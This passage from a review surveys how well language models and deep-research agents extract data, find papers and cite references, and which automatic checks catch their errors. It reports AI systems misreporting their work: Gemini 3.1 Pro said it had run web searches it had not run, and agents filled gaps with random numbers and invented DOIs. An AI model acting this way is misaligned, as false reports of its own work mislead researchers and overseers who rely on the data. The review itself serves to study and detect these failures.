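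Similar marking choices affect the other studies. Simmons and colleagues rated 42% of cells as fully accurate but 68% as acceptable, because they allowed mistakes that a human reviewer might reasonably make. Oami and colleagues accepted a background cell if about 80% of its information was right but required exact numbers for outcomes, so some of the gap between background and outcome accuracy comes from the marking.

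Some of the measured error may also come from the reference standard. Kosuri and colleagues examined 1,003 discrepancies between the models and published reviews, and attributed 68% to the reference data or the scoring. In some cases the reference was wrong or blank. In others, the human reviewers had followed an unwritten convention, such as calculating a standard deviation that the paper didn't report. The team was judging its own system, on a sample weighted towards difficult fields, so the 68% may not hold elsewhere. Even where the model wasn't at fault, a reviewer who needs the standard deviation still has to calculate it. In the psychology study, the human coders could consult supplementary files, while the models had only the paper.

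Some of the scores are probably also slightly too high, because Simsa, Simmons and Kosuri and their colleagues all refined their prompts or field definitions on papers from the same collections they used for testing.

| Study | Models | What was scored | Result | Invention counted separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanov and colleagues | Seven, 2026 | Cells; a missed entry loses all seven | 82.5–95.7% right | No |
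| Simsa and colleagues | Five, 2025–26 | Cells; "check" is not right | 79.6–91.3% right | No |
| Kosuri and colleagues | Three, 2026 | F1 over all fields | 74–90% | No |
| Simmons and colleagues | Llama 3-70B, 2024 | Cells without any error | 42% right | Yes: 1.2% of cells |
| Oami and colleagues | Three, 2024 | Outcome cells, exact numbers | 28–81% right | Yes: 1% of cells or less in the first session |
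| Serdiukov and colleagues | One Qwen model, 2025 | Sequences that passed automatic checks | 208 of about 1,500 | Yes, in a separate test |

### Which fields fail

Comparisons within a study are safer because the papers and the marking are the same. In these comparisons, accuracy often depends more on the field being extracted than on the model. In the psychology study, the five models together got the sample size right in 98.1% of papers and the number of measurements per day in 97.2%, but the software packages used to estimate the networks in only 72.6%. Kosuri and colleagues found that their three models scored within about 0.05 of each other on each collection of papers, while scores across collections ranged from 0.741 to 0.898.

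Models make fewer errors on fields that a paper states once, in predictable words, than on fields that require a judgement or a complete list. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) gives an extreme case from 536 papers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both matched the human answer every time on whether the authors stated their model's purpose, but in only 32% and 37% of papers on the authors' detailed disciplines, where several boxes could be ticked. In the psychology study, one missing or extra item made a whole list wrong, which helps to explain the low score for software packages.

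A model can also get a seemingly easy field wrong because a paper contains several plausible answers. When asked for the period of a study, Llama 3-70B sometimes gave the dates when the journal received or accepted the manuscript. When asked which outcomes a study had measured, it sometimes took them from the introduction or from remarks about future research. Only one of its 24 answers on outcomes was fully accurate.

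This explains why the studies seem to conflict. Numbers were easy to get right in the calcium experiment, yet models often get them wrong in medical reviews. In a medical form, the treatment group and time point are usually fixed and the model has to supply the number, so a mix-up shows as a wrong number. Romanov and colleagues started from the number, so a mix-up showed in the cells that describe it. If a model wrongly pairs ester E with 118 °C, the melting point of its starting acid, a checker who starts from the compound will see a wrong temperature, while one who starts from the temperature will see a wrong compound.

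Whole entries are therefore wrong much more often than single cells. Tan and colleagues found average F1 scores of about 65 for single fields and about 43 for linked ones, such as a variable with its unit or a pair of variables with the strength of their association. Much of this drop may be arithmetic, because two cells that are each right 65% of the time will both be right only 42% of the time if their errors are independent. Tan and colleagues, however, see linking as a special weakness of the models. In *SciLitBench* (2026), an older model, Llama 3.3-70B, got every field right for only 4 of the 33 papers that reached the extraction stage.

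Tan and colleagues also found that supplying papers one at a time, rather than about ten together, raised the average score for the linked fields on variables and methods from 38.1 to 48.3. There was no such gain for single fields such as location or sample size.

Omissions are the other persistent weakness, particularly where results are spread over several tables or appear only in the text. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested models on reports of medical trials, and all of them had high precision but poor recall. Prompts tailored to the task raised recall by up to 15%, more than asking the models to review their own answers or combining several models.

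A clear definition can help a model fill in a field it would otherwise get wrong. Kosuri and colleagues removed the hints, rules and examples from their forms and left only a description of each field. The median loss in F1 was only 0.014. But on a form about diagnostic tests for oral cancer, Claude's score fell from 0.724 to 0.247, and the other two models' scores fell by about as much.

Some errors come from the wording of the prompt. Simmons and colleagues wanted the dates of the study period, but their prompt asked for "the duration of the study" and gave "10 weeks" as an example. The model returned nothing in 7 of 24 cases. Their prompt about participants asked the model to describe any relevant subgroups, and it sometimes supplied subgroups for studies that had none.

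## Error rates when the model must find the sources itself

Finding the right papers is a large part of compiling a dataset, and models are much worse at it than at reading papers they are given. Romanov and colleagues asked seven deep research agents to rebuild the calcium table without giving them any of its sources. Every agent received the same model-written prompt and could cite up to 20 research articles from before 2005. The team ran each agent five times, compared its citations with the 19 papers behind the original table, and checked by hand whether the cited papers existed.

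The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in its research mode, found 53.7% of the 19 papers on average, or about ten. GPT-5.5 found 38.9%, and Edison, an agent built for literature searches, found 29.5%. Some agents varied a lot between runs. Opus 4.8 found between 37% and 74% of the papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 5% and 37%.

Two of the seven agents invented references. Qwen3.7-Plus cited 60 different papers over its five runs, and 27 of them (45%) do not exist. Another 31 were real papers with errors in the authors, year or journal, which leaves two correct citations. GLM-5.2 invented 20 of its 69 (29%). These shares may be somewhat higher than in a single report, because a real paper cited in all five runs counts once, while each run can invent a different one.

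The agents had to find the papers as well as extract the values. After the team pooled each agent's five runs, Opus 4.8 had 39.9% of the cells right, GPT-5.5 had 37.1% and Edison had 34.6%. When Opus 4.8 was given eight of the papers and used a prompt it had written itself, it scored 85.5%, so most of the difference probably comes from the search. Of the constants the agents did find, between 84% and 89% were within a factor of two of the expected value, a loose standard that still rules out most misread exponents.

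For the better agents, omission is now a larger problem than invention. A researcher who looked up every paper that Opus 4.8 cited would find that they are all real, but would still be missing about nine of the 19. To discover this, the researcher would need a second search or a statistical estimate of how many papers the first one missed.

### Which papers go missing

Part of the shortfall comes from the design of the test. With 19 expected papers and a limit of 20, an agent could find them all only if it chose at most one other paper. A relevant paper that the 2006 review left out earned no credit. Paywalls probably contributed too, since 37% of the real papers that the agents cited were closed to the public. An agent can cite such a paper after seeing only its abstract, which may not give the temperature or magnesium concentration of each measurement.

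Recall is also low when written rules decide which studies belong. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, took the questions of 20 Cochrane reviews from mid-2026, published too late to be in the models' training data. They put each question to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in ordinary chat mode, with web search available but without deep research. Posing as a patient, a clinician or a researcher, they collected 36 answers to each question.

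On average, a single answer contained 39.2% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included. The average was 63.1% for ChatGPT, 37.0% for Claude and 17.3% for Gemini. Only 23 of about 7,700 citations matched no real publication, and all 23 came from Claude. Another 3.0% of citations referred to a real study but had some detail wrong, such as the year or the first author.

Gemini's recall is low mostly because its lists are short. It named about four studies per answer and ChatGPT about 16, though a similar share of each list (69% and 65%) was also on Cochrane's list. These recall figures may slightly overstate how well the chatbots find studies themselves, because a chatbot with web search can find a review that has already collected them. The researchers told the chatbots not to rely on reviews, but Claude mentioned a Cochrane review in 66 of its 240 answers and said in 17 that it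 had used a review to identify or check studies.

Asking again finds more studies, but not all of them. The 36 answers combined contained 328 of the included studies, or 74.2%. ChatGPT found 303 of these, and the other two chatbots added only 25.

The missing studies were also smaller, with a median of 97 participants against 195 for those found. After Liu and colleagues adjusted for publication year, citations and open access, each doubling of a study's size raised its odds of being found by 50%. Small trials often report larger effects than big ones, so a dataset that lacks them may give a different combined result, whereas losing studies at random would make the result less precise without skewing it.

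Some common measures can be high even when a model misses many relevant sources. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, a study of the literature on dental implants, human reviewers found 124 articles and judged 23 of them relevant. ChatGPT's deep research mode found only 11 of the 23, but its accuracy was 88.7% because accuracy also counts irrelevant articles correctly left out. There were 101 of these, so an empty list would have scored 81%. The agent's advantage is speed, as it took 19 minutes while the two human reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

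Recall is lower still when measured against papers that experts chose by judgement. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) collected 72 surveys of research on language models, each citing an average of 53 papers, and gave seven deep research agents only the topics. The best of the seven, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the cited papers, and 29.3% of the papers it listed were among those the experts had cited. Three newer agents found at most 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers at lower precision. Two experts writing about the same topic would not cite all the same papers, so this is weaker evidence of omission than the Cochrane comparison.

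### Agents asked to build a whole dataset

In *Self Driving Datasets*, Jones, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave five research systems five harder tasks, each stated in a single sentence. One was to find all molecules with reported oral bioavailability (the share of a swallowed drug that reaches the bloodstream) in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The other four concerned lethal doses, links between genes and diseases, the location of proteins in the cell, and whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain.

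Claude's Research mode and GPT-5.4 Deep Research replied with reports on how one might build the dataset, so the team had a coding agent carry out their plans. Jones and colleagues then sorted what the five systems did into three strategies. The systems reformatted existing databases, mined a small number of papers with many false positives, or produced huge tables that were mostly invalid. The results for oral bioavailability show the first two:

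| System | Origin of the entries | Entries | Share with a PubMed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | The drug database ChEMBL and three smaller collections | 32,609 | 93.8% |
| BioMNI-Phylo | ChEMBL and its own text mining | 14,089 | 99.0% |
| Claude Research | Four existing collections | 4,525 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | One collection from 2014 | 995 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Deep Research | Its own text mining | 823 | 100% |

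The 4,525 entries from Claude Research contain only four different PubMed numbers in the last column. Each number identifies one paper, and these four lead to papers about whole collections of data, not to the papers that reported the measurements.

Copying a good database is a quick and sensible way to build a table, and it makes invented values unlikely, but the new table also has the old one's errors and gaps. Merging databases that overlap can also count the same measurement more than once. Claude Research's table on passage into the brain drew 20,177 entries for 8,716 molecules from four collections, and some are probably duplicates.

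The third strategy produced the most striking failure. For links between genes and diseases, the plan from Claude Research led to a table of 38.4 million entries, of which only 0.92%, or about 350,000, were valid, although 99% carried a PubMed number. One likely cause is the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, one of the merged sources. Besides links that curators took from papers, it contains a very large number of inferred links, where the only connection between a gene and a disease is a chemical that affects both.

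The false positives in the text-mined tables are harder to judge. The appendix lists between 92% and nearly 100% of GPT-5.4 Deep Research's mined entries as valid, but these percentages come from the agents and measure only whether an entry is well formed. An entry with a real molecule, a plausible percentage and a real PubMed number can pass that test and still be false, so the high percentages need not contradict the description of the strategy.

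Jones and colleagues also compared the five systems with their own, Starling, although they counted the rivals' entries at face value, which favours the rivals. Starling extracted about 164,000 entries on oral bioavailability from its collection of papers. Even if many of those were wrong, the 823 entries that GPT-5.4 Deep Research extracted would be a small part of what the literature contains.

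### References written from memory

When a model has no search tool, invented entries become the main problem. Researchers have measured invented references more than any other kind, because checking whether a paper exists is fairly easy.

The largest recent test is by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it in full, with an identifier. The models came out between 2023 and 2026, and none could search the web. The team then looked for every title in four indexes of publications. Of 24,518 answers:

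- 55.4% named a paper that none of the indexes contained.
- 30.9% named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it.
- 12.0% named a real paper without a working identifier.
- 1.7% declined to give a reference.

Models invented references at very different rates, from 10.2% of answers for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. The average for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%. Opus 4.8 has the lowest rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. Among the references it did give, 21.3% were invented, compared with 13.0% of all answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. The rate among answers that give a reference is the better guide to how far to trust a reference.

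Even the real papers often came with false details. Among references with a working identifier, 97.1% gave the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% gave the right list of authors. When the list was wrong, the models had usually given the first author correctly and made up the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers with working identifiers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of these and Sonnet 4.5 in 28.7%. Some identifiers belonged to a different paper. One answer combined the correct title of a paper on immunotherapy with an identifier that leads to a paper on economics. Of all the answers, 14.9% were correct in every field.

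The test may be harder than normal use because in 50 of the 69 passages, the team had removed an invented reference that had appeared in print, so there may be no paper that fits the gap. However, any real paper counted, whether or not it supported the passage, so the share of references that a researcher could use may be lower than 14.9%.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites error rates from 18% to 95% in earlier tests, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked. It also describes a 2025 study by Niimi, in which references to often-cited papers were more accurate. A model probably does worse on papers that its training text seldom mentions.

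### Invented web addresses

Giving a model a search tool reduces invented references only if the model cites what the search returns. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined web addresses cited by eight models with web search and two deep research agents, all from 2025 or earlier. They counted an address as invented if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had never stored a copy. By this test, each system invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses it cited.

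Other dead addresses did have an archived copy, so the page had once existed. Search engines return some pages that have since disappeared, so a model that relies on its search results should sometimes cite one. But the archive had never stored any of the dead addresses that four OpenAI models gave. This suggests that these models wrote at least some addresses from memory, although each gave only 18 to 35 dead addresses.

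Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the archive test can inflate them, because it counts a real page as invented if the page has disappeared and the archive never copied it. They also did not check whether the pages that opened supported what the model had written.

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied 11,309 of their 15,430 addresses and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search models.

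### Why rates with and without search should stay apart

Averaging the error rates of models that can search with those of models that can't is even more misleading, because access to sources changes which errors a model makes. The best evidence comes from *MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026), which tested the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, with different access to sources. The task was to give the magnetic order of 18 materials, meaning the directions in which a material's magnetic moments point and how that pattern repeats through the crystal. The model answered from memory, then with the abstracts from a single literature search, and then as an agent that could search repeatedly and read open-access papers. The test included six runs per material in each setup.

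The model's combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.548 from memory, 0.676 with the abstracts and 0.839 as an agent. From memory, the titles it cited led to no indexed paper for 25% of the orders that could be checked. With the abstracts, it usually named the right kind of order but left out how the pattern repeats in 85% of cases, probably because abstracts seldom give this. Where a cited paper was real and had an abstract, the abstract contradicted the model's claim in 17% of citations from memory and 7% of the agent's. The test was small, and Sun and Peng built the agent, but differences between models can't explain the result.

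The same contrast appears across studies. Opus 4.8 invented about a fifth of its references when Topaz and colleagues tested it without search, and none when Romanov and colleagues tested it in its research mode, though the two tasks differed.

| Study | Access to sources | Unit | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | None | Answers from 26 models | 55.4% (range 10.2–98.4%) |
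| Sun and Peng, memory only | None | Magnetic orders with checkable citations | 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | Web search | Citations from three chatbots | 0.3% |
| Romanov and colleagues | Deep research | Different papers cited by each agent | 0% for five agents, 29% and 45% for two |
| Rao and colleagues | Web search or deep research | Web addresses from each system | 3.0–13.3% |

Suppose a team takes half its references from a model without search that invents 35% of them, and half from an agent that invents none but misses half the literature. The average rate of invention is 17.5%, which is wrong for both halves. If the team relied on this average, it would spend its time badly, because the first half needs every reference looked up, while the second needs a search for what is missing. An average over published tests also depends on how many models of each kind the researchers happened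 to include.

A product's name is not enough to tell which case applies. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, a small test of six chat tools, the share of invented articles ranged from none for OpenEvidence, a medical tool, to more than 80% for ChatGPT. Yet Liu and colleagues got no invented references from ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 and web search. Asking a model to search may not be enough either. Romanov and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, outside its deep research mode, repeatedly failed to run the web searches they requested and typically reported that it had run them. Anyone who builds a dataset this way should therefore keep the log of searches and opened pages, because the finished table does not show whether a reference came from a search or from memory.

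## Automatic checks before a person looks

Programs can find many of these errors before anyone opens a paper. Most automatic checks test what the model returned, so they are better at removing false entries than at recovering missing ones.

### Blanks and substitute data

The first safeguard is in the instructions given to the model. *From archive to resource* (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that the drug companies Bayer and Roche built to recover details from old reports of animal studies, such as whether the animals had fasted before a blood test. Bayer told GPT-5.4 to extract only what the text explicitly supports and to leave every other cell blank. The system then searched the report again for each blank field separately.

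The output format must also allow blanks. Sharma (2026), in *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, had a model small enough to run on a laptop fill in a fixed template from papers about computer simulations of very thin materials. When the template required a number that a paper didn't give, the model sometimes inserted a placeholder such as 0.0 or 1.0, which later software would treat as data.

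A model that is allowed to leave a field blank may still fill it with a wrong value. Bayer's reports often omitted the method of anaesthesia, and only 32.5% of the values the system returned for that field were even partly right. Models also often mark a value as unreported when the paper gives it. In the best of Sharma's three hardware set-ups, this was true of 53% of the settings marked as unreported. Sharma's automatic checks tested only the values the model returned, so they could not find these omissions.

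A ban on substitute data needs a program to enforce it. After their agents had filled gaps with random numbers and invented DOIs, Kuznetsov and colleagues made their software stop the run if either happened. They also recommend inspecting an agent's code before it runs and rejecting it if, for example, it contains results typed in as fixed numbers, but such rules catch only the kinds of invention that somebody has thought of.

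Real data can be a bad substitute too. In one of the group's sessions, an agent lost access to the high-resolution version of a climate model, used another version and correctly logged the change. The resulting average covered a different set of simulations from the one the researchers had chosen. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore want a stated policy on substitutions, and want every download to come with a list of what the agent requested, what arrived and what was missing.

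### A passage and page for every value

The Bayer and Roche systems returned each value with the words it came from, the page number and the name of the report section, so a person can open the report at the right place.

The passage also shows what kind of error the model made. Sometimes the model had used a section that did not contain the answer. This usually meant that the request was vague or that there was a fault in preparing the documents, such as a program dropping the title page with the laboratory's name on it. In other cases the model had the right section but misread it, and the teams corrected this mainly by rewording the instructions for that field.

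On 39 reports that Bayer had not used to refine its prompts, average precision was 95.1% and recall was 99.1% across 28 fields that its older database also held. These figures are somewhat inflated, because partial matches counted as correct and some values came from the database instead of the model.

Roche's system, which used GPT-4.1, named the test laboratory correctly in every report. It did worse on the anaesthetic given before a blood sample, with a recall of 100% but a precision of 73%. It repeatedly listed drugs used to kill the animals as anaesthetics, and entered Mauritius as the supplier from the phrase "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys". In both cases, the quoted words can appear in the report even though the entry is wrong.

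### Matching the passage and the number

A model can invent a quotation as easily as a number, so the next step is to search the source for each quotation. Sharma's program ignored differences in capital letters and hyphens, and accepted a quotation if all of it, or any six words in a row, appeared in the paper. It found 93.3% of the quotations this way.

The six-word rule allows for small copying errors, but it also accepts a real phrase followed by an invented number, so a second check searched the paper for the number itself. This check removed 51 values, or 16.4% of those it could test. Some were well-known constants that the model had apparently memorised. For example, it entered the 3.64 Å spacing of penta-graphene, a form of carbon, for papers about other materials. Other removed values formed a smooth series of plausible energies.

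This rate comes from a very small model, and larger ones invent far less when given the paper. But the check takes almost no computation, and a program can repeat it later without calling the model again.

*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds new results on perovskite solar cells to a database without human help. Because a number may look different in the paper and in the table, the system searches the PDF for several forms of it. For an efficiency of 21.3%, it searches for 21.3, 21.30, 21% and 0.213. For a voltage of 0.548 V, it also accepts 548, the same value in millivolts. It deletes any value it can't find in one of these forms.

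Each extra form makes the program less likely to delete a true value, but more likely to find a match by accident. For example, a paper that mentions 21% humidity would seem to confirm the efficiency. The search also fails for true values that appear only in a figure, or that the model correctly calculated from other numbers, as it had to for some of the calcium constants.

SCILIRE, a system by Bölücü and colleagues, keeps unmatched values, shows the researcher how strong each cell's match is, and leaves the decision to the researcher. This works better for descriptions, which models often reword.

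Every cell in an entry can be a good match even when the cells don't belong together. Bölücü and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 18 datasets, counting an entry as right only if all of it matched, and the average F1 score was 16.3. It rose to 22.5 when the model was also given a similar corrected example. In four trials, working researchers changed between 7% and 35% of the values in the first round.

The ester from the chemist's table shows why. Suppose the sentence in paper C reads "Esterification of the acid (m.p. 118 °C) gave E, m.p. 64 °C". The model enters 118 °C, the acid's melting point, for E and quotes the whole sentence. The table below shows the results of the checks for this entry and for the invented one from paper D.

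| Check | Ester E, 118 °C, paper C | Naphthalene, 79 °C, paper D |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper exist? | Yes | No |
| Is the quotation in the paper? | Yes | There is no paper to search |
| Are the compound and number in the quotation? | Yes | Yes, if the model invented a suitable quotation |
| Is the value plausible for a melting point? | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Accepted, but wrong | Rejected |

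Sharma found a real case of this. A paper gave the lattice constant (the spacing of the repeating pattern of atoms) of a silicon sulphide, and the model recorded it under pure silicon. The entry passed the quotation check, and Sharma discovered the error only by reading the entry.

The same problem arose in a dataset on cold spray, a method of coating surfaces with metal powder. According to *HUGO-CS* (2026), many of the false entries contained real measurements that the model had grouped or filtered wrongly. The model produced twelve "experiments" from one paper by recording strength and hardness separately for the same samples. From another paper, it took values summarising other people's experiments. Searching the papers for these numbers would have found them all, so it would not have caught the errors.

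The quotation alone shows that some entries are wrong. In 30 cases, Sharma's model marked a setting as reported but quoted a sentence stating that the paper did not report it. The text search accepted each quotation because it was in the paper.

### Looking up references

A program can check whether a paper exists by searching for its title or identifier in indexes of publications. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compares ways of doing this on 2,526 references, some genuine and some faulty. There are 14 kinds of fault, including dead DOIs, real papers listed with the wrong authors or journal, and entirely invented papers.

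Testing only whether the DOI works caught 22% of the faulty references in the main comparison. Many references have no DOI, and a faulty reference can have a working one. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* also reports that when a model cites a real paper, it gets the DOI wrong most often and the title least often. A bad DOI is therefore weak evidence that the paper doesn't exist.

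Searching several indexes raises the question of what to do when they disagree. Kim and colleagues searched CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv for every title and applied three rules to the same results:

| Rule for flagging a reference | Faulty references flagged | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any index lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Fewer than half the indexes have it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three indexes lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

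The first rule is nearly useless, because each index covers only part of the literature and a genuine paper is often missing from one of them. The last rule seldom flags a genuine paper, but it misses faulty references whose titles are real, so Kim and colleagues recommend combining the last rule with a search for contradictions, such as a real title listed with the wrong authors.

The program described in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) relies heavily on titles, and it missed six fabricated references whose titles were close to those of real papers. In two cases the authors matched as well. In two others the program had found no authors, and its scoring rule used the title score in place of the author score, so the missing field counted in the reference's favour.

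A checker can also make ClimSight's mistake of treating a failed search as one that found nothing. One of the indexes refused Kim and colleagues' queries, and such a checker would have flagged genuine papers. A successful lookup shows only that a paper exists, so Kuznetsov and colleagues also compare each citation with the sources in the agent's session to catch real papers that the agent cited without retrieving them.

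### Units, ranges and arithmetic

The next checks test whether a value is possible. Shabih and colleagues convert every quantity to a standard unit and flag those of the wrong kind, such as a voltage in a field for current. They also use a law of physics that links four of the fields. Under standard light, a solar cell's efficiency is:

- efficiency (%) = current density (mA/cm²) × voltage (V) × fill factor (%) ÷ 100

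The fill factor measures how much of its theoretical power a cell delivers. A cell with a current density of 24.0, a voltage of 1.10 and a fill factor of 80% should have an efficiency of 21.1%, the product of the three. If the model takes a voltage of 1.05 from another cell in the same paper, the calculation gives 20.2% instead of the reported 21.1%. The system discards any entry whose calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points.

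This is one of the few automatic tests that can catch real numbers in the wrong entry. It misses the error if all four numbers come from the same wrong cell, or if the numbers are right but the material is wrong. As with the magnetic field values, invented numbers can also be consistent with each other.

Of the entries that models extracted, 99.6% pass this test, compared with 82.2% of those that people entered in an older database. The system had already discarded most of the model-extracted entries that failed, so the gap doesn't show that the models were more accurate. Some of the older entries are also averages over several cells, and averages need not satisfy the formula exactly.

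Range limits can also remove true values. Shabih and colleagues drop any entry with an efficiency of 27.5% or more to exclude cells with more than one light-absorbing layer, but this would remove a record-breaking cell with one layer. Sharma's program instead flags an unusual value and leaves it unchanged, because the source paper may really report it.

### Asking the same model again

The remaining checks compare several answers to the same question. When Romanov and colleagues had seven models extract the calcium data five times each, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs, 19.2% were right in some and wrong in others, and 4.4% were wrong in all five. The three best models were right in all five runs for 87.7% of values, and the other four for 67.9%.

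A person who checked only the values that switched between right and wrong would therefore miss errors in about 5% of the rest (4.4 ÷ 80.8). The true figure may be lower, because a model can give a different wrong answer each time, which would show up as disagreement.

Repeating the run also protects against an unlucky result. Kimi K2.6 got 95.2% of the values right in one run and about 79% in each of the other four, but it got 89.0% right in at least three of the five runs. The gain is small for models whose results vary less between runs, and there was none for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

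The researchers then tested whether disagreement between runs can point to errors. They gave the models ten papers on brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. For each paper, the models answered 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it reported how many organoids the researchers had sampled. Two scientists answered the same questions. Where the two agreed, Romanov and colleagues compared their answer with the majority of a model's five runs:

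| Split between the five runs | Majority answer matched both reviewers |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 93.2% |
| 4–1 | 65.0% |
| 3–2 | 55.2% |

Even one run that differs from the rest is a strong warning that the entry may be wrong. When the runs split 3–2, the majority answer is hardly more reliable than a coin toss, so a person should look at the paper.

But unanimous answers are so common that they still contain many of the errors. Depending on the model, all five runs agreed on 81.7% to 92.6% of the questions. If they agree on 85 out of 100 questions, about 6 of those 85 answers will be wrong, as will about 6 of the 15 on which the runs split. Checking every split would then find only about half the errors.

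A majority vote is a bad way to combine runs that sometimes fail completely. Sharma's model returned nothing for 21 of 69 papers in at least one of three runs, and a vote would have counted each empty run as evidence that the paper reported nothing. Sharma instead kept every value whose quotation passed the text search, regardless of which run produced it. This raised the number of filled cells from 440 in the best single run to 475, but all three runs returned nothing for 17 papers.

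Comparing repeated runs is also useful only if the runs can differ. When Sharma moved the model to a graphics card with enough memory to hold all of it, three runs gave identical output, so their agreement was not evidence that the output was right.

### Asking different models

In the organoid experiment, the majority vote of five runs of one model matched the reviewers in 89.2% of cases. The majority vote of five different models, each run once, matched them in 93.3%, and that of three different models in 92.1%. Models with different training make some different mistakes, so a vote among them can correct an error that one model would repeat.

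Comparing two models' answers does not catch mistakes that both models make. Suppose two models are each right for 90% of cells and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer 87% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for only 1% of cells, and about 1% of the answers they agree on are false. If both fail on the same tenth of the cells, about 9% of the answers they agree on are false. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which of the shared ones are false.

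When several models make the same error, it often has a single cause. If a scanner misreads E's melting point of 64 °C as 84 °C, every model that reads the scanned text will enter 84 °C. An ambiguous instruction can also mislead several models in the same way. One of the ten organoid papers was a concept paper, an odd choice for questions about experimental methods, and only Claude Opus 4.7 pointed this out without being asked.

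The 87% figure comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. Multiple choice makes it easier for two models to pick the same wrong answer, so the 87% figure may be lower for data extraction.

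*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. Suppose that each of N models is right with probability p, and that ρ is the average correlation between any two models' being right. The share of models that are right on a question then has a variance of:

- p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, and a majority vote becomes reliable as long as p is above one half. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, five models give the same variance as about 1.7 independent ones, and even a hundred give a higher variance than two independent ones.

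*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models were more likely to agree on wrong answers, as were models from the same developer or with the same architecture, so choosing the most accurate models doesn't avoid the problem. Choosing models for their diversity helps slightly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests than equally capable groups. The difference was about one answer in a hundred on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. It was largest, at 4.3 in a hundred, on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, but there the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions in a hundred unanswered. That is worthwhile for a dataset, because a person can look up an unanswered question.

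The models should answer separately. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment in which several agents debated their answers. When one persuasive agent argued for wrong answers, the group became less accurate and agreed more on those answers.

Agreement among models can also reveal errors in the reference data. In the calcium experiment, nearly all the models differed from the reference standard in the same places, and the researchers found that the standard contained a wrong conversion factor, a wrong temperature and wrong magnesium values. They could tell whether the standard or the models were wrong only by going back to the papers, and disputed entries in general need a human decision.

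### A model as judge

A model judge checks an entry against its supporting passage and accepts or rejects it. In principle it can catch errors that a text search can't, such as the 118 °C that belongs to the acid. Starling, the dataset-building system of Jones and colleagues, uses such a judge.

Many published accuracy figures for judges come from the easier task of comparing extracted entries with an expert's answers. Shabih and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether an extracted description meant the same as the expert's, for example whether two chemical formulas named the same compound. It was right in 97% of 43 difficult comparisons. The judge in the Bayer and Roche project compared each value with an expert's entry and graded it correct, partially correct or incorrect. A new dataset has no expert answers to compare with, so these results don't show how well a judge would do there.

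A judge needs the evidence. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a test in which a model had to detect faults that researchers had planted in the methods of AI-written studies. Its accuracy was 55% when it had only the paper and 82% when it also had the code and logs. For extracted data, the equivalent evidence is the passage, the text around it and the headers of any table.

It is also safer to limit what a judge can do. In Sharma's system, a model reviewed finished results and could downgrade them, but it could not overrule a failed test. On the laptop it returned no usable verdict in 3 of 13 attempts, and in those cases the ordinary program's decision stood. A judge from a different developer is probably better than the extracting model itself, since related models share more of their errors.

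### False alarms

Every check also flags some correct entries. Kim and colleagues measured how often models flagged genuine references when judging them from memory. The rate ranged from 5.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Rewording the request changed the rate by 10 to 37 percentage points for the same model.

How much work this causes depends on how many references are faulty to begin with. Kim and colleagues estimate that the share in papers submitted to conferences is around 2%. In a list of 10,000 references, 200 would then be faulty, and their measured rates imply the following results:

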